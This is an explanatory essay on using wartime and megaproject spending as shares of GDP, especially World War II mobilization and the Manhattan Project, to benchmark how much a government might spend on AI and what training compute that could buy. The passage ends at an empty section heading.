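# Wartime and Megaproject Spending as Shares of GDP: A Benchmark for State AI Investment

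## How spending as a share of GDP serves as a benchmark

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists and budget officials often state the size of a government program as a share of GDP, so that a war in the 1940s or a space program in the 1960s can be compared with a budget today. The White House's *Introduction to the Historical Tables* (2026), a guide to the US government's long-run budget data, lists proportions, including percentages of GDP, as the most common comparisons.

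Since about 2017, AI forecasters have used this method to estimate how much a government might spend on AI if it made the technology a national priority, based on what governments spent on earlier priorities. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak and spending on NASA at 0.8 percent during the Apollo program. In the US economy of 2025, those shares came to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Forecasters then convert the dollars into computing power. Several choices in the calculation can each change the answer by a factor of two or more.

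### Why forecasters do not simply adjust for inflation

The more familiar way to compare an old cost with a new one is to adjust the old cost for inflation. For large projects, this gives a figure that looks oddly small. *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, by the economists Officer and Williamson, uses the example of the Empire State Building, which cost about $41 million in 1931. Adjusted with the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, that cost is $507 million in 2011 dollars. The same share of GDP in 2011 was about $8.1 billion.

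The second figure is sixteen times the first because real output grew sixteenfold over those eighty years. A price index adjusts only for inflation, while a share of GDP also adjusts for real growth. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* explains that less material and labor were available in the past, so a building of a given size took a larger share of them. Economists call this opportunity cost, the value of what society gave up. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, class wars and capital investments as "projects" and warn that adjusting for inflation alone is often misleading. They find that different measures can give answers up to 2,000 times apart for comparisons between 1800 and the present.

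The gap between the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, the two favorite precedents of AI forecasters, depends on whether spending is measured in dollars or as a share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or $4 billion in an average year, and Apollo's at $98 billion, or $7 billion in an average year. It also finds that annual spending on each peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP.

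Unlike a price index, a share of GDP doesn't measure how much money a buyer would need today for the same goods, so the $8.1 billion figure for the Empire State Building is not an estimate of what a second one would cost to build. A forecaster who carries a share forward also makes a political assumption, that a country's willingness to spend grows in step with its income. That may be wrong in either direction, because a richer country can spare 0.4 percent of its output more easily but may also have promised more of its budget to other things. Social Security, which had only just begun to pay monthly pensions when the Manhattan Project started, now takes more than a fifth of federal spending, according to the White House. Measuring projects by their share of the federal budget changes the ranking of the precedents again. The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project at 1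 percent of federal outlays in its peak year and Apollo at 2.2 percent, since the wartime budget was so much larger relative to the economy.

Share of GDP is still the best single measure of how large a burden a country has been willing to carry. It is a poor guide to what the money will buy, so converting spending into computing power requires separate steps.

### Peak-year, average-year and cumulative shares

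"The program cost 1 percent of GDP" can mean several things. Suppose a program costs $10 billion over five years, including $4 billion in the most expensive year, in an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-year share: spending in the most expensive year divided by that year's GDP | $4 billion / $1,000 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Average-year share: average annual spending divided by annual GDP | $2 billion / $1,000 billion | 0.2 percent |
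| Cumulative share: the whole cost divided by one year's GDP | $10 billion / $1,000 billion | 1 percent |

All three results are correct, but confusing them leads to large errors. A forecaster who read the 1 percent as an annual rate would estimate $10 billion in each of five years, or $50 billion in total, five times the program's actual cost. Applying the 0.4 percent to all five years would give $20 billion, twice the actual cost.

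The peak-year share is useful for judging how much a government can spend in a single year, and the average share for judging how much it can sustain. Cumulative shares are the most likely to mislead, because a long, modest program can total more than a short, intense one. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal research on energy technology cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars from 1974 to 2008, more than Apollo, but reached only 0.1 percent of GDP in its peak year.

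A cumulative share also depends on which year's GDP is the denominator. If the invented economy grew by 5 percent a year, the same $10 billion would be 1 percent of GDP in the first year and about 0.8 percent in the fifth. The choice between fiscal and calendar years matters too, especially for older American figures. The federal fiscal year now runs from October to September, but until 1976 it ran from July to June, so fiscal 1944 began in July 1943. The White House tables divide spending by the GDP of the fiscal year. Dividing by calendar-year GDP gives a slightly different share, and the difference can be noticeable when the economy grows as fast as it did during the war.

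### What counts as the program's spending

Apollo's share of GDP depends on whether the estimate counts only the program or all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's 0.4 percent is for the program, while the 0.8 percent in Berg and Ho is for the whole agency. That difference explains only part of the gap. According to the Service, NASA had $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. Counting the whole agency would therefore raise the 0.4 percent to only about 0.6 percent, so the two sources probably also use different figures for NASA's budget.

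One common cause of such mismatches is the difference between budget authority, which is permission to commit money, and outlays, which are the actual payments. If Congress approves a large construction program in one year and the agency pays for it over the next five, budget authority peaks sharply in the first year, while outlays are spread over the following five at a lower annual level.

A third possible boundary is the whole sector, including private companies' spending on the same technology. Budget statisticians also classify federal spending by function, grouping activities by their main purpose regardless of which agency pays. These boundaries would matter a good deal for a state AI program, since its money might pass through several departments and its work might overlap with that of private laboratories. A forecaster who compares a single past program with AI spending across the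 whole sector is comparing unlike things.

When a government buys a rocket, it draws engineers and metal away from other uses, but when it pays a pension, the pensioner decides what to buy. Economists call payments like the pension transfers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Visual Essay* (2026) defines the government spending counted in GDP as consumption and investment, which leaves transfers out. Budget tables often show transfers as a share of GDP too, but that share is little help in judging a government's capacity to build things. Federal grants to state governments for roads fall between the two kinds of spending, because Washington pays and the states do the buying.

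Spending totals can leave out most of the money a government lends. For loans made since 1992, the US federal budget has recorded only the subsidy cost, which is the government's expected net loss over the life of the loan, in present value. If the government lent $100 billion to companies that build data centers and expected to lose $5 billion in present value, the budget would show $5 billion.

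A program's spending as a share of GDP can also exceed what it adds to GDP when some of the money buys imports. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton observed that AI investment was making a big contribution to American growth, but that its net effect was more modest because much of the money went to imports. An AI program worth 1 percent of GDP could therefore use much less than 1 percent of the country's own labor and materials, with the rest of the work done in foreign chip factories. Such a program would strain the domestic economy less than the percentage suggests, but would depend more on foreign suppliers.

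### One percent of US GDP in 2026

GDP here covers everything that workers and property inside the United States produce, valued at market prices, whoever owns the property. This is the definition in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was $33.010 trillion, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. This is an annual rate, or what the country would produce in a year at that quarter's pace. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then raised annualized growth in current-dollar GDP from 5.6 to 6.2 percent. Growth at that rate from the second quarter's $32.563 trillion would put third-quarter GDP at about $33.06 trillion.

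One percent of annual US GDP is about $330 billion, up from about $312 billion a year earlier. The amount rises with economic growth and inflation. Berg and Ho calculated that 0.4 percent of GDP was $122 billion in mid-2025, and the same share is now about $132 billion.

### From a share of GDP to training compute

AI forecasters care about spending mainly because of the computing it buys. Computing is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, and its training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. Berg and Ho put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

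Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, measured in FLOP per second per dollar.

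With these terms the conversion fits on one line:

Training compute = share of GDP × GDP × fraction spent on hardware × price-performance × length of run × utilization

The table explains each factor and gives the value that Berg and Ho used for their Apollo-sized case.

| Factor | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | The part of a year's output that the program may spend in a year. | 0.8 percent |
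| GDP | The size of the economy, which turns the share into dollars. | about $30.5 trillion (implied) |
| Fraction spent on hardware | The part of the budget left for computing hardware after other costs. | 0.8 |
| Price-performance | The speed that each dollar of hardware buys. | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar |
| Length of run | The time for which the hardware works on one model, in seconds. | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
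| Utilization | The fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves in practice. | 0.4 |

The units are consistent, because dollars times FLOP per second per dollar gives FLOP per second, and multiplying that by seconds gives FLOP.

The formula as written covers hardware bought in a single year. Berg and Ho add up three years of purchases, with price-performance improving by a factor of 1.3 each year, which multiplies the result by about four. They then double it on the assumption that the run uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the quoted price-performance. Their final figure is therefore about eight times the single-year result. Part of that increase comes from assuming that spending stays at NASA's peak share of GDP for three years, which the NASA precedent alone does not support.

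Because the formula only multiplies, an error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion. A forecaster who uses 0.8 percent of GDP for Apollo will estimate twice as much training compute as one who uses 0.4 percent, even if they agree about chips. The formula also assumes that the last dollar buys as much as the first, so it overstates what very large budgets can buy.

### Reference classes and spending ceilings

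A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide to a new one. Choosing it takes judgment, and the choice can affect the forecast more than the arithmetic that follows. The Congressional Research Service faced this choice when politicians called for a Manhattan Project for energy. It compared the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, and energy research by their funding, the threat that drove them, the clarity of their goals, and who would use the results. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on a private market. The Service concluded that the two earlier programs were of limited use as models for energy policy, even where the funding was comparable. The same criteria apply to AI, which already has a large private market.

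A forecaster usually uses the reference class to set a spending ceiling, the largest share of GDP that the forecast allows AI spending to reach. A ceiling is necessary because rapid growth, if extended indefinitely, would eventually make AI spending larger than the whole economy. How much its exact level matters depends on whether the forecast is meant to predict when spending levels off or how much is spent afterward. If spending starts at 0.1 percent of GDP and its share doubles every year, it reaches a ceiling of 0.4 percent after two years and one of 1 percent after about three years and four months. The higher ceiling delays the leveling-off by only about sixteen months, but from then on the program has two and a half times as much money every year.

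## 1940 to 1945: total mobilization in World War II

The United States spent less than 2 percent of GDP on its military in 1939 and more than 43 percent in 1944. Its military spending has not come close to that share since the war. Economists use the term "mobilization" for a state's redirection of a large part of the economy to one purpose.

| Year | National accounts, calendar year (percent of GDP) | Federal budget, fiscal year (percent of GDP) |
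|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.8 | not listed |
| 1940 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1941 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| 1942 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| 1943 | 42.7 | 37.0 |
| 1944 | 43.3 | about 37 |
| 1945 | 37.2 | about 37 |
| 1946 | 12.3 | about 19 |

The calendar-year column shows defense spending from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* as a share of GDP from FRED. Budget shares through 1943 come from the Economic Report of the President's *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt* (2012). Later budget shares are estimated by dividing outlays from The Budget for Fiscal Year 1992's *Outlays by Superfunction and Function* by the average GDP of the two calendar years that each fiscal year straddled. For fiscal 1943, this method gives 36.1 percent, about a percentage point below the official share, so the true budget peak in fiscal 1944 was probably closer to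 38 percent.

### Why published peaks run from 37 to over 40 percent

The choice between fiscal and calendar years matters most when spending is changing quickly. Fiscal 1942 ended in June 1942, less than seven months after Pearl Harbor, so its share is 17.8 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for calendar 1942.

Near the peak, the difference between fiscal and calendar years explains very little of the gap between the two measures, because the national accounts put defense at about 43 percent of GDP in both 1943 and 1944. The budget figure is lower because it counts less. Federal agencies paid out $79.1 billion for defense in fiscal 1944, while the national accounts average $92.0 billion over calendar 1943 and 1944. The national accounts include estimated depreciation on military equipment and buildings, which is not a cash payment, and they record some purchases at delivery instead of payment.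 These two differences probably account for most of the gap.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) uses the higher measure and reports that defense spending exceeded 40 percent of GDP in 1943 and 1944. The St. Louis Fed's *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* shows a similar figure for 1944, 40.7 percent, but the match is a coincidence because that series covers all federal spending, including civilian programs.

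Historians sometimes publish much higher American shares because they use a smaller denominator. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reports American war spending in 1944 as 41.9 percent of gross national product, an older measure close to GDP, but 54 percent of net national product, which leaves out depreciation and indirect taxes. For comparisons with today's GDP, the appropriate wartime share is between 37 and 43 percent.

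### Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan

The American war effort was the largest in absolute terms, but Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan all devoted larger shares of their income to the war. The economic historian Mark Harrison compares these shares in his overview in *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998), using military outlays as a percentage of national income.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
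|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |

The Soviet row uses constant 1937 prices, while the other rows use current prices. Weapons became cheaper and food more expensive in the Soviet Union during the war, so current prices would make the burden look much lighter than it was.

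Britain moved 38 percent of its national income to military use between 1939 and 1941, faster than the American shift of 31 or 32 percent between 1941 and 1943. The Soviet Union moved 44 percent in two years. Japan moved 43 percent, but only between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing, and its economy collapsed soon afterward. Germany's economy also collapsed after its military share peaked at about three quarters of output, by Harrison's estimate. Britain kept its share above 50 percent for four years without a major breakdown in food or power supplies. Harrison attributes this to the transport, commerce and administration of a rich country.

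Under Lend-Lease, the United States sent Britain and its other allies weapons, food and other goods worth about 15 percent of its own military spending. Harrison notes that these goods appeared twice in the official figures, once in American defense spending and again in the war budgets of the countries that received them. To remove the double count, he separated the war supplies that each country used from those that it financed at home. In 1943, Britain used supplies worth 57 percent of its net national product but financed only 47 percent. The United States used 47 percent and financed 53 percent, so measured by what each country financed, it was more heavily mobilized than Britain. Germany used 76 percent and financed 60 percent, taking much of the difference from conquered territory.

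### What the American money bought

Gross investment made up about 44 percent of defense spending in 1943, or $38.1 billion out of $86.8 billion, according to DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)*, a copy of an official series. Investment in the national accounts includes ships, aircraft and other durable weapons as well as bases and factories. The rest covered military pay, food, fuel, ammunition and other running costs, plus depreciation.

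Construction peaked early, judging by DBnomics' *National defense (line 8)*, a narrower investment series with the size and timing one would expect of military construction. The series reached $10.3 billion in 1942, about 6 percent of GDP, and fell to $2.5 billion in 1944, while the rest of defense investment, mostly weapons, rose from $16.1 billion to $34.3 billion. The federal government also financed two-thirds of the investment in manufacturing plants and equipment between July 1940 and June 1945, and encouraged most of the rest with tax concessions, according to *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs 2009, first printed in 1992).

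Budget officials classify far more defense spending as capital than the national accounts do. *Major Public Physical Capital Investment Outlays in Percentage Terms*, in the Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, puts defense capital spending at 30.3 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943, about four-fifths of all defense outlays. The national accounts put it at about 19 percent of GDP for calendar 1943. The budget definition evidently includes most munitions, even those that soldiers used up within months.

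Military pay took a growing share of military spending as the armed forces expanded from 1.6 million people in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1944. Harrison estimates that the United States spent $4.20 on munitions for every dollar of military pay in 1940, $2.40 in 1944 and $1.80 in 1945. Even so, the United States produced $3,700 worth of munitions per member of its armed forces in 1944, against $2,200 in Britain and $1,400 in both Germany and the Soviet Union.

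According to Higgs, American manufacturers produced 297,000 airplanes, 86,338 tanks, 64,500 landing vessels, 6,500 other navy ships, and 5,400 cargo ships and transports between mid-1940 and mid-1945. The atomic bomb program was small compared with this production effort.

### Where the resources came from

Most of the American war effort came from additional production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* rose by 92 percent between 1939 and 1944. Even using an older series in which output grew by only about half, Harrison found that growth supplied two-thirds of the increase in war spending.

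The economy could grow this fast because the Depression had left workers and factories idle. Unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944. Higgs attributes the fall to conscription, since the armed forces gained 10.9 million people while the number of unemployed dropped by only 7.5 million. Many people who had not been looking for work also took jobs. Civilian employment rose from 47.6 to 57.9 percent of the population aged 14 and over, and the average manufacturing week lengthened from 38.1 to 45.2 hours.

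Not all of this growth was due to the war. *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, notes that manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, before the United States entered the war. Some of that increase was rearmament, but a good part was recovery from the recession of 1937 and 1938. A comparison that starts in 1939 therefore makes the war's burden on civilians look smaller than one that starts in 1941 does.

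Multiplying real GDP by the non-defense share gives a rough measure of what was left for civilian use, assuming military and civilian prices moved together. By that measure, non-defense output in 1943 was about 4 percent higher than in 1939 but almost 10 percent lower than in 1941. Private investment fell the most, by 64 percent in real terms between 1941 and 1943, according to Higgs. By official estimates, Americans consumed about as much in 1943 as in 1941, and almost 4 percent more in 1944. But they had less choice, because manufacturers stopped making cars and the government rationed gasoline, tires and many other goods.

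The government paid for the war mostly by borrowing. Federal receipts rose from 6.8 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 13.3 percent in fiscal 1943, according to the Economic Report of the President, while the deficit grew from 3.0 to 30.3 percent. Borrowing covered about 70 percent of federal spending in fiscal 1943. Federal debt held by the public rose from 44 to 71 percent of GDP in the same three years, and the Federal Reserve kept interest rates on government bonds low to support the borrowing.

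Borrowing spread the financial cost into later years, but the steel and labor had to be supplied during the war. Households earned high wages but found little to buy, so they saved in bonds and bank accounts. Without controls, this unspent income would have pushed prices up steeply, so the federal government capped prices and rents. It also limited contractors' profits.

### The dispute over wartime GDP

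GDP combines different goods and services by valuing them at their prices. Market prices give some indication of what buyers think goods are worth. But by early 1943, the American government set or controlled most prices and decided who could obtain scarce materials, so it is unclear what the GDP total meant.

During the war, Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national income accounting, argued that the prices of weapons and civilian goods were not comparable, and that no index could properly connect prewar and wartime prices when many of the weapons had not existed before. He also thought that the official figures allowed too little for inflation. His estimate of the 1944 price level, published in 1952, was 13.4 percent above the official one. Official indexes missed black-market prices and the declining quality of goods in shops.

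Kuznets also asked whether a bomber should count as final output. He reasoned that in peacetime, government spending belongs in national product only when it provides something to consumers or adds to the capital stock. He saw defense as mostly a cost of keeping society safe enough to produce those things. He made an exception for a war of national survival, when victory becomes as important a purpose as individual welfare. Higgs rejects the exception. He argues that if defense is a maintenance cost, it remains one when a country needs much more of it, so military spending should be excluded from the total, which greatly changes measured output in the 1940s.

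| Measure of real output (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, as published in 1990 | 126.9 | 178.1 | 192.7 | 153.1 |
| Kuznets, corrected for prices | 121.8 | 132.5 | 135.8 | 151.0 |
| Kuznets, peacetime definition | 121.7 | 117.6 | 122.1 | 146.5 |
| Higgs, without any military spending | 119.4 | 102.2 | 105.4 | 144.8 |

In the official output series, the war years were a boom, and a slump followed in 1946. Excluding military spending, output fell by 14 percent between 1941 and 1943, then jumped by 27 percent in the first year of peace. Using a price index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, Higgs estimates that consumption per person also fell, by 6 percent between 1941 and 1943.

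Higgs's case is persuasive about living standards but weaker as an objection to the military share, because a government that wants to know how much output it can divert has to count what was diverted during the war. He anticipates this reply, arguing that output totals cannot measure production either, because any total depends on the values assigned to goods and wartime controls had suppressed the only meaningful ones.

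Employment figures avoid the problem because they don't depend on prices. In his own table, the armed forces, the military's civilian staff and the defense industries employed 40.3 percent of the labor force in fiscal 1944, very close to the military share of GDP. Revaluing the spending doesn't change much either. Harrison put the 1944 share at 41.9 percent at current prices and 39.9 percent at 1939 prices. Harrison's later overview gives 45 percent at 1958 prices. Even if price controls caused statisticians to undervalue all civilian output by 10 percent in 1944, correcting the error would only reduce the national accounts share from 43 to 41 percent.

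Estimates of growth are far less certain. Real output rose by 93 percent between 1939 and 1944 in one series and by 36 percent in another, so nobody can say very precisely how much of the war effort came from extra production.

### Redirecting output at full employment

An economy with no idle workers or factories must take nearly all of its additional military output from civilian use or from abroad. It could therefore increase military output by less than the United States did for the same civilian sacrifice.

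Between 1941 and 1943, American non-defense output fell by an amount equal to about 8 percent of 1941 GDP on the official figures, or about 13 percent on Higgs's. Defense already took 12 percent of GDP in 1941, so if total output had not grown, the same cut would have raised the military share to between 20 and 25 percent. Reaching 43 percent without growth would have required a cut equal to 31 percent of GDP, more than twice the actual one.

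Britain made a larger sacrifice. Harrison's estimates imply that by 1943 it had diverted resources equal to about a quarter of its 1939 national product from civilian uses. Together with the military spending Britain was already financing, equal to 8 percent, this would have come to about a third of national product if the economy had not grown. Net imports worth about a tenth of national income eased the burden.

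The Soviet Union is the best test, because its economy was already at full employment before the German invasion. Its military spending rose from 17 percent of GDP in 1940 to 61 percent in 1942, but much of that increase came from GDP falling by about a third as Germany occupied Soviet territory. Harrison's figures imply that military spending grew by an amount equal to about 23 percent of 1940 GDP, roughly half the 44-point rise in the share. He doubts that the country could have kept up its domestic effort of 1942 for more than a year.

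The supply of labor also limits mobilization. Harrison finds that when Britain was making the largest effort it could sustain, it had about one defense worker and two civilian workers for each member of the armed forces, so half the workforce had to stay in civilian jobs.

It is also hard to tell how much idle capacity contributed to the speed of these changes. Government spending in the major economies rose by an average of 15 percent of GDP in the first full year of war, according to the Economics Observatory, but economic growth made the increase easier to sustain in almost all of them.

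The three Allied cases suggest that a state fighting a major war from full employment could move roughly 10 to 25 percent of its output out of civilian use within two to four years. With existing defense spending included, its military share might reach a fifth to two-fifths of prewar output. The lower end is the better guide for a country that wants to avoid deep cuts in consumption, though even that level required rationing and price controls in the United States.

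## 1942 to 1946: the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. In its most expensive year it took roughly 0.4 percent of GDP, while the war as a whole took more than 40 percent. Some AI forecasters cite a figure of 1 percent, but they mistake a cumulative share for an annual one.

President Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work through a new office, the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves.

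### Where the money went

Most published cost figures come from an appendix to *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a page from the study behind *Atomic Audit*, lists the costs by site. Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) also separates plant costs from operating costs. Their totals agree because they share a source, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

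| Site or activity | Purpose | Cost through 1945 ($ million) | Share of total (percent) | Plant costs as a share of the site's cost (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27 | 89 |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic uranium enrichment | 478 | 25 | 63 |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Utilities, headquarters, a laboratory and a third enrichment plant | 199 | 11 | 62 |
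| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21 | 87 |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | 103 | 5 | 20 |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 | 4 | 50 |
| Other research and development | Research outside the main sites | 70 | 4 | 91 |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2 | 61 |
| Heavy water plants | A backup for the plutonium reactors | 27 | 1 | 59 |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100 | 73 |

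Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State accounted for 84 percent of the project's spending. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that dominates popular accounts of the bomb, accounted for 4 percent. All research, including Los Alamos and the laboratory at Oak Ridge, made up only 9 percent. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research.

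Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant." Wellerstein guesses that it covers construction and other one-time purchases, while "operations" covers daily costs such as labor and electricity. The 91 percent figure for research suggests that the category included much besides buildings.

Part of the money went to duplication, because nobody knew in 1942 which production method would work. The army built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant as well as the plutonium reactors. It also built heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the reactors, but used little of their output during the war. In the summer of 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Y-12 enrichment plant had operating problems, the K-25 enrichment plant lacked a usable barrier for separating uranium, and the Hanford plutonium site was short of uranium fuel. Spending had by then reached $100 million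 a month, close to the project's peak, and the government still did not know whether any of the plants would deliver in time.

Brookings puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks. It calculates an average of $5 billion for each of the four bombs and test devices built by then. That average is a poor guide to the cost of a fifth bomb, because most of the money had gone into plants that could keep producing bomb material.

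### Why the peak year was 1944

The Congressional Research Service, the source of the 0.4 percent figure, gives 1946 as the peak year, but other sources suggest 1944. Brookings says spending was highest that year, and Statista puts the monthly peak in mid-1944, with a decline during 1945. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, shows that construction employment at Oak Ridge and Hanford peaked in early 1944 and that the whole workforce shrank quickly from September 1945.

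The spending totals rule out calendar 1946. Statista gives $2.19 billion through the end of 1946 and Brookings gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. The difference leaves about $0.3 billion for 1946, or 0.13 percent of GDP.

Fiscal 1946, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946, is hardly more plausible. To reach 0.4 percent of GDP, the project would have had to spend about $0.9 billion in those twelve months. It could have spent at most $0.3 billion of that in 1946, which leaves at least $0.6 billion for the second half of 1945. The project would have had to spend at least $100 million a month, the rate of mid-1944, while thousands of workers were leaving.

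The Service's two peak shares, 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal outlays, also fit 1944 better than 1946. Together they imply that federal outlays were about 40 percent of GDP, close to the actual 40.7 percent in 1944. In fiscal 1946 defense spending was only about 19 percent of GDP, so civilian spending would have had to be larger than that for total outlays to reach 40 percent. The Service probably gave the right shares but the wrong year.

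A complete table of spending by calendar year is hard to find, but the totals and the monthly rate limit how much could have been spent in 1944, when GDP was about $224 billion. Spending reached $100 million a month only toward the middle of that year. Twelve months at that rate would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.53 percent of GDP, which is therefore close to an upper limit. A share of 0.4 percent would mean about $0.9 billion, or an average of $75 million a month.

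| Period | Spending ($ billion) | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 (estimate) | about 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1942, 1943 and 1945 together (remainder) | about 1.0 | 0.2 in an average year |
| 1946 | about 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Total, 1942 to 1946 | 2.19 | 0.2 in an average year |

The 1944 estimate could be off by about $0.2 billion either way, which would put the peak-year share between 0.3 and 0.5 percent of GDP. A share of 1 percent is implausible because the project would have had to spend more in 1944 alone than it spent from 1942 through 1945.

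### How 0.4 percent became 1 percent

The higher figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. It states that the project's three-year cost of $2 billion was nearly 1 percent of US GDP in 1945. The arithmetic is correct, since GDP that year was about $228 billion, but the figure compares three years of spending with one year of GDP.

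A year later, Carey (2018) wrote in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the United States had spent "1% of annual GDP" on the project. In a footnote, he quotes Allen and Chan's sentence in full but describes 1 percent as the project's peak spending. He then used that share to estimate that a government might spend at most $200 billion on a single AI experiment. At 0.4 percent, the same reasoning would have given about $80 billion.

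### Cost growth and secrecy

The Congressional Research Service reports an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was fifteen times that, although it covers two more years. The project spent more in 1944 than in 1945, so at least half of the $1.89 billion must have been spent by the end of 1944. That is at least six times the estimate for the same period.

The priority given to speed explains some of the growth. A supplement to the official Manhattan District history describes a policy of saving money wherever this did not harm the mission, but speed came first until the bomb had succeeded in combat.

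Congress had little chance to object to the spending. In his February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson called it "a constant problem" to get the money while keeping the project secret. He wrote that the funds came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and from a War Department account called "Expediting Production." Shortform's *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress*, a summary of a New York Times podcast, describes $800 million hidden in an innocuous budget item, which would have covered most of a peak year's costs.

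Accounts differ on how much the leaders of Congress knew. The Congressional Research Service, citing Groves and later historians, writes that they gave the War Department a "blank check" in February 1944 while remaining "completely in the dark." The podcast summary says that a select group of lawmakers was secretly briefed on the need to pay for an atomic bomb. Patterson's memo, the only one of these accounts written at the time, falls between the two. It mentions a talk with the Speaker and other House leaders about a year earlier, and secret sessions in which officials had described the project to a House subcommittee "in a general way." Ordinary members knew even less, and the Secretary of War discouraged them when they asked questions.

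This kind of financing depended on the size of the war budget and on the army's other construction, which was already huge. The same share of GDP would be much harder to hide in a peacetime budget, and legislators would probably have to approve the sixfold overrun.

### Priority for scarce materials

During the war, a project needed a priority rating as well as money to get steel, copper or machine tools. The War Production Board, the agency that controlled American industry, required manufacturers to fill orders according to these ratings. Manhattan District (1947), the army's history of the priorities program, records how the bomb project's rating rose.

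| Date | Rating or power |
|---|---|
| July 1942 | AA-3 for the project as a whole |
| September 1942 | Authority to assign AAA, the emergency rating, to individual orders |
| March 1943 | AA-2X for the project; top urgency standing for machine tools |
| July 1944 | AA-1 for the project |

Officials deliberately kept the project's modest first rating level with other war construction so that it would not attract attention, and used the AAA power when an ordinary order would have arrived too late. From June 1943 the project could also buy machine tools and other capital equipment without the Board's usual prior approval. The Board issued hundreds of special directives to keep the project's orders on schedule or move them ahead of others. By May 1944, War Department and manpower officials had agreed that finishing the plants should take priority over any other activity in the country.

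According to the army's history, the project could not have succeeded without this priority. The claim is credible because other war programs were competing for the same materials and the plants were built in about two years, though the office making it had its wartime privileges to defend.

The project's share of GDP therefore understates how much it took from the rest of the economy. GDP includes what the government paid for a machine tool, but not the delay to whichever program would otherwise have received it. The project also used a larger share of some resources than its share of GDP. It used about 0.9 percent of the electricity generated nationally, roughly twice its peak share of GDP, according to research by Cameron Reed that Wellerstein cites in a reply to readers of his article. Wellerstein rejects the popular claim that Oak Ridge alone used a seventh of the country's electricity.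 A government that spent 0.4 percent of GDP on AI without similar powers would have to outbid private companies for chips and electricity.

### Spending after the bomb worked

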